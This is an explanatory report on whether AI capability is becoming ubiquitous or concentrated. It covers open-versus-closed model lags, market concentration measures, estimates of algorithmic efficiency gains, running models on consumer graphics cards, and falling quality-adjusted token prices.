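# Whether AI Ability Becomes Ubiquitous or Concentrated: Forecasts and the Signals That Tell Them Apart

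## What it would mean for AI ability to be everywhere, or in few hands

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which can write text, program computers and answer questions on almost any subject. When one of these companies develops a new ability, rivals may later offer it too, its price may fall to a tenth, or it may appear in a file that anyone can download. It may also remain with the company that developed it. Forecasters disagree about which to expect. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, written for the chip start-up Taalas, Bajic expects AI to spread as computing did, from room-sized machines to smartphones. Moggi (2026) argues in *The AI Regime* that improving AI by scaling it up, as firms do, leads to concentration.

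Part of this disagreement is about definitions. "AI ability" could mean the best ability anyone has or a level that was impressive three years ago, and "everywhere" could describe who can get it, who can afford it or who actually uses it. A forecast that doesn't specify which meanings it uses can be true under one reading and false under another.

### Models, computing power and weights

An AI model, which may spread widely or stay in few hands, is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that computes with them. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens one at a time. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

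Training is the long computation that sets the weights. Inference is running the finished model, which happens with every request. Both use floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model when it came out in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 21 trillion trillion operations.

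A model's ability no longer depends only on its training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers now let models use more computing power on intermediate steps before answering, with especially large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Two people with the same model may therefore have access to different levels of ability, because the one who can pay for more computing per question gets better answers to hard questions.

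A closed model runs only on computers operated by its maker or the maker's partners. Customers send it requests through a website or an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Epoch's records divide both groups further. Open-weight models are listed as unrestricted, limited in how they may be used, or open only to non-commercial users. The closed models include some without an API, which customers could reach only as a hosted service, and some that their makers have described but not released.

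### Four questions inside one word

Someone who calls an AI ability "ubiquitous" may be answering any of these:

1. Can people obtain it?
2. What does it cost them?
3. Do they use it?
4. Can a few suppliers take it away again?

Anyone with an internet connection and enough storage can download a model whose weights are published. Cost can still be a barrier, because the largest open-weight models need hardware that few households own. The list price of a company's newest model may rise from one year to the next while the quality-adjusted price, meaning what buyers pay for a fixed level of ability, falls steeply. Reports that AI is getting more expensive can therefore be accurate at the same time as reports that it is getting cheaper.

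Use should be divided further into breadth (the share of people, firms or countries that use AI at all) and depth (how much of their work it does). Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, and that over half the population uses AI in some countries but probably less than a tenth does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure breadth, so they count a person who asks for a recipe once a week the same as a person who has handed over most of a job. Low figures also don't show why people aren't using AI. They may lack access, lack money or see no reason to use it, and each cause would call for a different forecast.

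People often overlook whether a model's maker can withdraw it. The maker of a closed model can raise its price, refuse a customer or retire the model. None of this is possible with published open weights, because copies are already on other people's machines. Bengio and colleagues treat this irreversibility as a hazard, since nobody can recall a model that proves dangerous, but it also protects a business that has built its work around the model. That protection covers only the version already published. The maker can keep the next one closed, and the business still has to own or rent the chips to run the model.

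The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five scenarios British officials use to test policies, separates some of these questions by treating "distribution and model access" as one uncertainty and "adoption" as another. One of its statistics shows why this is necessary. By late 2025, about 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which in terms of breadth is about as close to ubiquity as any new product gets, yet all of them depended on one company, OpenAI, to keep the service running.

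### Why both can be true

AI ability can be measured against a fixed level or against the frontier. A fixed level, such as "as good as GPT-4 was in March 2023", doesn't change over time. The frontier is the best AI ability reached so far, so it rises whenever somebody does better. (The public frontier is the best ability among models that customers can use, and it may be lower if companies keep stronger models to themselves.) People who say that AI is becoming ubiquitous mostly mean a fixed level, while people who say that it is becoming concentrated mostly mean the frontier. The two claims would contradict each other only if they were about the same level on the same date. Otherwise, each can be true or false whether or not the other is true, which gives four possible worlds.

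| | A few firms hold the frontier | Many firms or countries hold the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **The fixed level is widely available** | Older abilities are cheap, downloadable or both. The newest come from a handful of companies, on those companies' terms. | Anyone can get the older abilities, and no small group controls the newest. A customer who loses one supplier finds another. |
| **The fixed level is not widely available** | A handful of companies has the ability and sells it to chosen customers, or keeps it for its own work. | Many laboratories or governments have the ability, and each keeps outsiders away from it. |

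The Government Office for Science expects roughly the top-left world. Drawing on desk research and expert workshops, it expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030 while many abilities behind the frontier become commodities. It gives no probabilities for this judgement or for its scenarios. One scenario, "Transformation Economy", shows what the top-left world might look like for Britain: AI spreads through most cognitive work, and the profits largely go abroad. Another, "Open Frontier", is closer to the top right. In it, progress slows, AI is widely distributed, and security measures struggle to contain many of the harms.

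The Office rates each scenario's distribution on a single scale, which has to cover how concentrated development is, how long a lead lasts, how much AI costs, and how open models compare with closed ones. The Office expects that few will control the frontier and that cheap, open models will be close behind it. A single score can't represent that combination, so the table uses two dimensions.

Every new ability begins in the bottom-left cell, because when a company finishes training a record-setting model, nobody else has the ability yet. Forecasters can usefully disagree about how long an ability stays there and whether some abilities never leave. The bottom-right cell looks the least stable, because any one of the many holders could sell access or publish weights. It would probably take a treaty or a shared fear of misuse to keep them all from doing so.

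Different levels of AI ability can fall in different cells at the same time. In the same week, GPT-4's old level may belong at the top left and the newest model's level at the bottom left. Anyone testing the ubiquity claim therefore has to name the level, and put numbers on "widely" and "few", before looking at the data.

### Putting a number on ability

Naming a level of ability requires a way to measure it. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few hundred science questions or programming jobs. Once the leading models score near 100 per cent, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and the harder one that replaces it has no results for models that everyone has stopped using. As a result, GPT-4 and a model from late 2026 may have hardly any informative benchmarks in common.

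The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by chaining many benchmarks together. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (the ECI itself), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, which governs how fast scores climb as capability passes difficulty. Epoch estimates all three from the results at once. When C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. Epoch works through two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope of 0.08, the expected score goes from 39 per cent for a model at 140 to 59 per cent for a model at 150. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same ten points take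 a model from 25 to 72 per cent. The steep benchmark separates models well near its own difficulty and poorly everywhere else.

Epoch AI defines the scale by two fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The units are arbitrary, there is no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, a website that redraws Epoch's data, the highest score rose from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch also compared scores with the length of tasks that models could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. When it launched the index, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling in task length, though that relationship may no longer hold.

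An ECI score does not mark a perfectly fixed level of ability, because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in. A model's score can therefore shift a little even when the model has not changed. "GPT-4's level" is also imprecise. Epoch's May 2026 table puts the March 2023 version at 126, with an uncertainty range of 121.5 to 134, and the June 2023 version at 122. The index measures general ability, so a specialised model that is excellent in its own field may score low.

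### Behind in months, behind in points

We can measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones in time or in score. The lag is the time since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given day. Epoch computed both for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

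Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap should mean a lag of about seven months. Much of the difference between that figure and the shorter lag Epoch reports comes from its rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch treats the open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grows to six months.

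A jump at the frontier also makes the two measures diverge. When a company releases a much better closed model, the gap in scores widens immediately, but the lag in time stays the same because the best open-weight model still matches the same older rival. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded both measures in June 2026 on a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model scored 60. The short lag would reassure a customer content with ability that is a few months old, but someone competing against users of the best model would care about the nine-point gap.

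The lag between closed and open models can be measured only after the open models have caught up. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's closed o1-preview, which came out on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, which crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Forecasters want to know when open models will match today's best closed model, and past lags are a guide to that only if open developers keep up their pace.

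Epoch thinks its estimates may be too small, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Companies also sometimes hold back their best models, which then have no public scores to compare.

### Counting the hands

For the other half of the question, how few the "few hands" are, economists and competition authorities have a standard measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares, in per cent:

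HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give an index of 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly gives 10,000, and a market of very many small firms gives a figure near zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classes a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The three firms are far above 1,800, and even five equal firms would exceed it, at 2,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, about 2.6 for an index of 3,800.

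The HHI is easy to calculate, but it is hard to decide what the shares should measure. Computing power, revenue and users can each give a different HHI for the same companies in the same year. The index also measures only the size of firms, not how much they depend on one another. If twenty firms with 5 per cent each all resold one company's closed model, the HHI would be 500, which would suggest healthy competition even though that one company could cut off every customer in the market.

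## How GPT-4's level of ability reached home computers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, people could get its level of ability only from OpenAI and its partners. Fifteen months later, anyone with a good gaming computer could download Gemma 2 27B, a small Google model whose answers people rated about as highly as those of an early GPT-4. In between, developers learned to train a model of that quality with far less computing power, and some published the weights of models small enough to run at home. Without published weights, more efficient training would have done little for home users, because nobody trains such a model on a gaming computer.

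### One improvement, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how cheaper training can spread an ability without ending anyone's lead. Their model starts with a developer who invests i dollars in computing power. Hardware converts the dollars into a number of operations, b, and algorithms convert the operations into performance, p:

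b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Chips that do more operations per dollar improve f_h, and training methods that need fewer operations improve f_a. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute efficiency.

Better efficiency moves the whole curve on a graph of performance against investment. Developers can reach a fixed level of performance for less money (the access effect) or get higher performance for the same money (the performance effect). A single discovery produces both effects. Epoch AI gives the example of filtering training data, which reduces the computing power that a given ability requires and raises the ability that a given amount of computing power produces.

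The access effect can be large. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, so the cost fell almost four-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell about three-fold a year.

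Pilz and colleagues then trace how an imaginary "Capability X", which a model gains once its performance passes a threshold, reaches three groups with different budgets. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI tools to their products, spend significant sums without trying to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. At first nobody can afford X. One round of efficiency gains brings it within reach of the large investors, a second within reach of the secondary actors, and a third within reach of the compute-limited actors. By then the large investors are far past X, because the same gains have also improved their own models. They may therefore still be the first to find each new ability, including dangerous ones.

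The leading developers' advantage matters less on tasks where there is little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more now barely improves them, and smaller developers can catch up. Even then, a leader may keep its customers if it has built its model into products they already use. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a very small advantage may still be worth a lot.

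The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions is true, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge. Leaders have raised their budgets quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Leaders also keep their discoveries to themselves. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4. Bigger budgets and secrecy both favour the leaders. Other companies reduce this advantage when they publish their models' weights, because everyone else can then use those models without paying to train them.

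### How long a follower waits

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, but simple arithmetic turns the access effect into a waiting time. Suppose a leader spends B dollars to reach a new ability, and the cost of reaching it falls g-fold every year. After t years the cost is B/gᵗ. A follower with a budget of B/k can afford it once B/gᵗ equals B/k, which gives

t = ln(k) / ln(g)

| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Follower with 1/10 of the budget | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
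|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Each tenfold cut in the follower's budget adds the same number of years to its wait, so a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget waits only three times as long as one with a tenth.

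The four rates come from published estimates of algorithmic progress, which count operations and leave out the falling price of hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year. Including this growth raises a 3-fold annual rate to 4.5-fold, and a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget then waits 3.1 years instead of 4.2.

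The formula describes one ability at a time. Leaders' training runs grow fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a follower whose budget stays the same waits longer for each new ability than for the one before. If it has a hundredth of the leader's computing power today, it will have a five-hundredth a year from now. At a sixfold rate, it would wait 2.6 years for an ability the leader reaches today and 3.5 years for one the leader reaches next year. GPT-4's level can therefore keep spreading while small developers fall further behind the frontier.

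### Why the estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

The 3-fold rate comes from a study of how well models predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the results of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

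L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues let each parameter and each piece of data count for more each year, and found the growth rates that best fitted the results. They estimated that the operations needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people usually round to three, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not the later stages in which developers teach it to follow instructions or to reason before it answers.

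A 6-fold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used the method behind the ECI to measure ability across 38 benchmarks. They modelled a system's capability C as

C = k · ln(F) + b

where F is the number of training operations, b is the quality of the training recipe and k is the amount that capability rises with extra computing power when the recipe stays the same. (This k is unrelated to the budget ratio above.) To estimate k they needed models of different sizes that shared one recipe, and they had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the operations needed for a fixed capability fell by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold.

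That figure is based on only twelve models. The estimate is 5-fold a year from the original Llama family alone, 4-fold from Llama 2 alone and 20-fold from Llama 3.1 alone. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no progress to 50-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

The 16-fold and 60-fold rates both come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post uses a more direct method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it lists the models that reached the score with less training than any model before them, then fits a line through the list. On the median line, the training needed to reach a score falls 16-fold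 a year. An average weighted towards the scores with better data gives 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60. Results for single scores range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

These studies differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure counts everything that helps a latecomer, including later training stages and distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out distilled models because they wanted to know how much compute better methods alone had saved. Copiers use distillation, so a forecaster asking how soon others can copy an ability should include it, and for that purpose 3-fold looks too low.

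The 60-fold estimate may also be too high. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks. Models that reason at length shift some computation from training to use, where MIRI's method doesn't count it. The method can also overstate progress when the first model to reach a score was trained inefficiently. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass one of the scores, after a very large training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with much less computation, but training had not become ten times more efficient in that week.

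Other estimates are near the low end. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares the text-prediction figure with a nine-month halving time for image recognition, or 2.5-fold a year. It also includes an estimate based on the prices of running open-weight models, which have fallen 3.2-fold a year (90 per cent interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold) at a fixed score on science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Bengio and colleagues give 2-fold to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency. For copying a known ability, 5-fold to 20-fold a year seems more plausible than either end of the published range.

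### Small budgets may get less from each discovery

All these rates depend on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half of the computing power. All the changes they tested, taken together, reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten.

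The exception was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from this that the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so they are extrapolating to far larger models. If they are right, algorithmic progress has favoured the developers with the most computing power, and the delay formula underestimates how long small developers take to catch up.

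*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that larger training runs drove most progress at the frontier, but that the computing power needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by as much as 8,000-fold over the period it covers. Some of that reduction came from methods that particular developers kept private or used in only one model, so a newcomer could not have counted on achieving all of it.

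### GPT-4 against DeepSeek-V3

According to Epoch AI's records, GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and scores 133. The computing power used for training had fallen 6.4-fold, or 2.8-fold a year.

The true rate was probably higher, because DeepSeek-V3 is better than GPT-4, and a model that only equalled GPT-4 would have needed less training. The seven-point ECI gap between the two models is about 0.29 in the units that Ho, Denain and colleagues use. With their average k, that gap implies a further 5.7-fold reduction. The combined fall would be about 37-fold in 21 months, or between 7-fold and 8-fold a year. This rough correction depends on the shaky estimate of k and on GPT-4's ECI score, which could be as high as 134, in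 which case no correction would be needed.

Comparing only two models can also mislead, because developers differ in how efficiently they train at any given time, by up to 61-fold according to *Secret Sauce*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has an ECI of 142 and took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version has the same score but took 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many. If that three-month drop were the general trend, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall several thousand-fold a year, which is far too fast to be plausible. The comparison between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 spans a longer period, so differences between developers distort it less, though they still affect it.

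### From the data centre to a gaming card

DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that a smaller company could match GPT-4, but not that a household could. A graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would take about 6,700 years to repeat GPT-4's training. To reach the same ability on that card within a year, the computation required would have to fall 6,700-fold, which would take about five years if it fell 6-fold a year and eight years if it fell 3-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats training at home as a serious long-term possibility and warns that if one consumer card were enough to train dangerous AI, governments could no longer control it by monitoring large computers.

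Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. The main obstacle is memory, because the graphics card has to hold all the model's parameters. Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, but users can round each one to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. A model with 40 billion parameters then shrinks from 80 gigabytes to 20, which fits on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory.

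In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier. The RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could hold models of up to 40 billion parameters. Epoch compared when these models and the best models of any size first reached the same scores. The lag was seven months on both GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. It was six months on the Artificial Analysis index and twelve on LMArena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

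Epoch's data also suggests that GPT-4's own level reached home computers around April or June 2024, depending on the test. Microsoft's Phi 3 Medium, released in April 2024 with 14 billion parameters, scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 31 for GPT-4's June 2023 version. This is weak evidence that the two were equal, because each question has four possible answers and guessing scores 25. On LMArena, Phi 3 Medium had 1,201 points and GPT-4 had 1,275, which means voters would prefer GPT-4 about 60 per cent of the time. Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, beat GPT-4 on both measures, with 36 per cent and 1,286 points. June 2024 is therefore the more convincing date, fifteen months after GPT-4 first came out. However, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is easier to match than the March original, because its ECI is about four points lower.

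Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as Gemma 2 27B. Developers can make a small model perform like a larger one by training it on more text or on a stronger model's outputs. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, notes that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o after training on 18 trillion tokens, though it has about a sixth as many parameters as Meta's largest Llama model. The extra training is worthwhile because a smaller model costs less to run on every request.

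### Whether a year is still enough

Epoch's study ends in August 2025, and the best models have improved a lot since then. The clearest later case in Epoch's records is Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model, released in February 2026 with a score of 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch's estimate, the frontier passed that score between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 on 16 April, a lag of ten to eleven months. The Qwen score is uncertain, and if the true value is at the low end of its range, the lag would be fourteen months.

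Two months later, Qwen 3.6 Flash scored 145.2, hardly any better. If it is as small as its predecessor, the lag was already more than twelve months.

Small models released in late 2026, such as Qwen 3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, need a higher score than earlier ones did to be within a year of the frontier. The best model in Epoch's table in November 2025 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with an ECI of 153, so a home-sized model needs to score about 153 in November 2026. If small models had improved since February at the frontier's long-run pace of 14 points a year, they would now score about 155. The lack of improvement between the two Qwen Flash models suggests that they might not reach 153. Small models were still narrowly within a year of the frontier in early 2026, but that shouldn't be assumed for late 2026 without scores for the new models.

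In Globaia's copy of Epoch's data, the frontier is at 174 in November 2026. A home-sized model that passed with a score of 153 would still trail it by about 20 points, which is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

People who run models at home report faster progress than these scores suggest. In an AI Engineer (2026) talk, Ahmad Osman says a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model running on one gaming card now beats the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. He adds that a year earlier, no model he could run at home worked well inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These are one enthusiast's impressions, but they cover long practical tasks that exam-style benchmarks don't test.

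Osman also predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about eighteen months after his talk, and he calls this conservative. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind the closed models in June 2026. If his forecast took until late 2027 to come true, home users would be around 21 months behind the frontier, well over Epoch's figure of one year.

Claims about phones are less certain. Tunguz, a venture investor, writes that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o and runs entirely on a phone. His chart shows a 450-fold reduction in parameters over 23 months, but it relies on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A small model can write short functions well and still be much worse than GPT-4o at other tasks.

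### A model built into a chip

Memory limits speed as well as size. To produce each token, a graphics card normally has to read the model's weights from memory. A 27-billion-parameter model stored in 4 bits per parameter occupies 13.5 gigabytes, so a card that reads 1,800 gigabytes a second can give one user at most about 130 tokens a second, however quickly it calculates. (Some techniques get round this by producing several tokens per reading.)

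Taalas avoids the problem by building a model's weights into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory. Bajic argues that the two main barriers to widespread use of AI are high latency, meaning slow responses, and "astronomical cost", and the chip is meant to lower both. He is writing for the company that makes the chip, so independent measurements of its speed and price should count for more than his account.

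The drawback is that the owner can't load a newer model onto the circuits, so the hardware would be out of date within months for someone who needs the newest ability. That isn't a problem for a manufacturer that wants GPT-4's level of ability in a toy, a car or a hearing aid. The owner also gets a model that nobody can withdraw. If Taalas succeeds, it will make older abilities more widespread without changing how concentrated the newest ones are.

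### The models that don't fit

Open-weight models have been getting larger, and the best of them are far too big for a gaming computer. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters occupies 500 gigabytes. That would fill sixteen RTX 5090 graphics cards, which would cost about $40,000, not including the hardware to connect them.

Newer designs reduce the computation a model needs, but not the memory. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 22 billion out of 235 billion. This cuts the number of calculations roughly tenfold, but all the parameters have to be ready because the next token may need different ones. At 4 bits, the weights still occupy 118 gigabytes, which requires four gaming cards. Users can keep part of a model in the computer's ordinary memory or on its disk, but it then runs much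 more slowly.

Memory may also get more expensive. Data centres and home computers compete for chips, and Epoch reports that demand for specialised AI chips still outstrips supply. If that demand doubled the price of memory, developers would have to halve the size of a model to keep the cost of running it at home the same. The delay formula assumes that costs only fall.

This objection refutes the claim that people can run the best open models at home. It matters much less for GPT-4's level of ability, because a model that good has been able to fit on one graphics card since 2024. People who can't run the best open models at home also don't have to depend on the companies that made them, because anyone with a data centre can host the published weights and rent out access. Epoch's records already include versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 hosted by other companies, Fireworks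 and Together.

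## What a fixed level of ability costs per token and per task

Companies that sell access to AI models usually charge more for output tokens, which the model produces, than for input tokens, which the customer sends. Analysts often combine the two into a single blended price by assuming three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its blended price was (3 × 30 + 60) / 4, or $37.50 per million tokens.

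Researchers use such prices to work out a quality-adjusted price, but they hold ability constant in different ways. Their estimates of how much this price falls each year range from 7 per cent to 900-fold.

### The cheapest model that passes

One method is to track the price of the cheapest model that has reached a chosen benchmark score. Epoch AI did this for many combinations of benchmark and score. One of its series starts from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 87 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects.

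| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 87 per cent | Blended price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $6.00 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | $3.50 |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 |

The price fell 83-fold in fifteen months, or about 34-fold a year. Most of the drop came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 19 times cheaper than the model before it. Up to the end of January 2025, days before its release, the price had been falling about threefold a year.

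Epoch found that prices fell by a median of 50-fold a year across all its series. The slowest series fell 9-fold a year and the fastest 900-fold, according to Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). According to Stanford's AI Index, as cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, which is about 19-fold a year.

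A developer can make such a series fall by tuning a small, cheap model to a popular benchmark. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch warns that its own index is probably unusually vulnerable to this kind of tuning, and that it doesn't account for reasoning models, which may cost less per token but need many more tokens to answer.

### Counting the tokens

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out this cost for whole benchmark runs. They took the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest price any provider offered at the time, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Then they fitted the equation

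log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer looking for value wouldn't choose it.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of a fixed level of ability fell 5.3-fold a year (90 per cent interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold a year (5.3 to 25.9). Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year. They had only 13 data points for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the interval runs from a slight rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

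They also divided the fall among cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition. Hardware for a given amount of computation gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. To isolate competition, they assumed that sellers of open-weight models can't charge much more than their costs, because anyone else can host the same model. The cost of reaching a given GPQA score with open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing that by 1.43 leaves 3.2-fold for better algorithms, and dividing the overall 5.3-fold fall by 4.6 leaves a factor of 1.15 for competition. On the mathematics problems, the same calculation gives about the same figure for algorithms but 2.5-fold for competition.

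This split depends heavily on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models instead of only the best value at each date, the cost of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Hosts of open-weight models may also have cut their margins during the period, in which case part of the 3.2-fold figure would be due to competition.

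The cost fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest. A forecaster who chooses a threshold near the frontier will therefore find a much faster decline than one who chooses an easy threshold in the same data.

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, by Emberson and Roodman, which Epoch AI published in September 2026, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score, counting all tokens, has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the five benchmarks used, which cover mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles. The cost fell by 50 to 52 per cent a quarter in mathematics and by 39 to 43 per cent in chess and the other puzzles. On average, it fell by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model set a new record, and by 32 per cent a quarter (about 5-fold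 a year) two years later.

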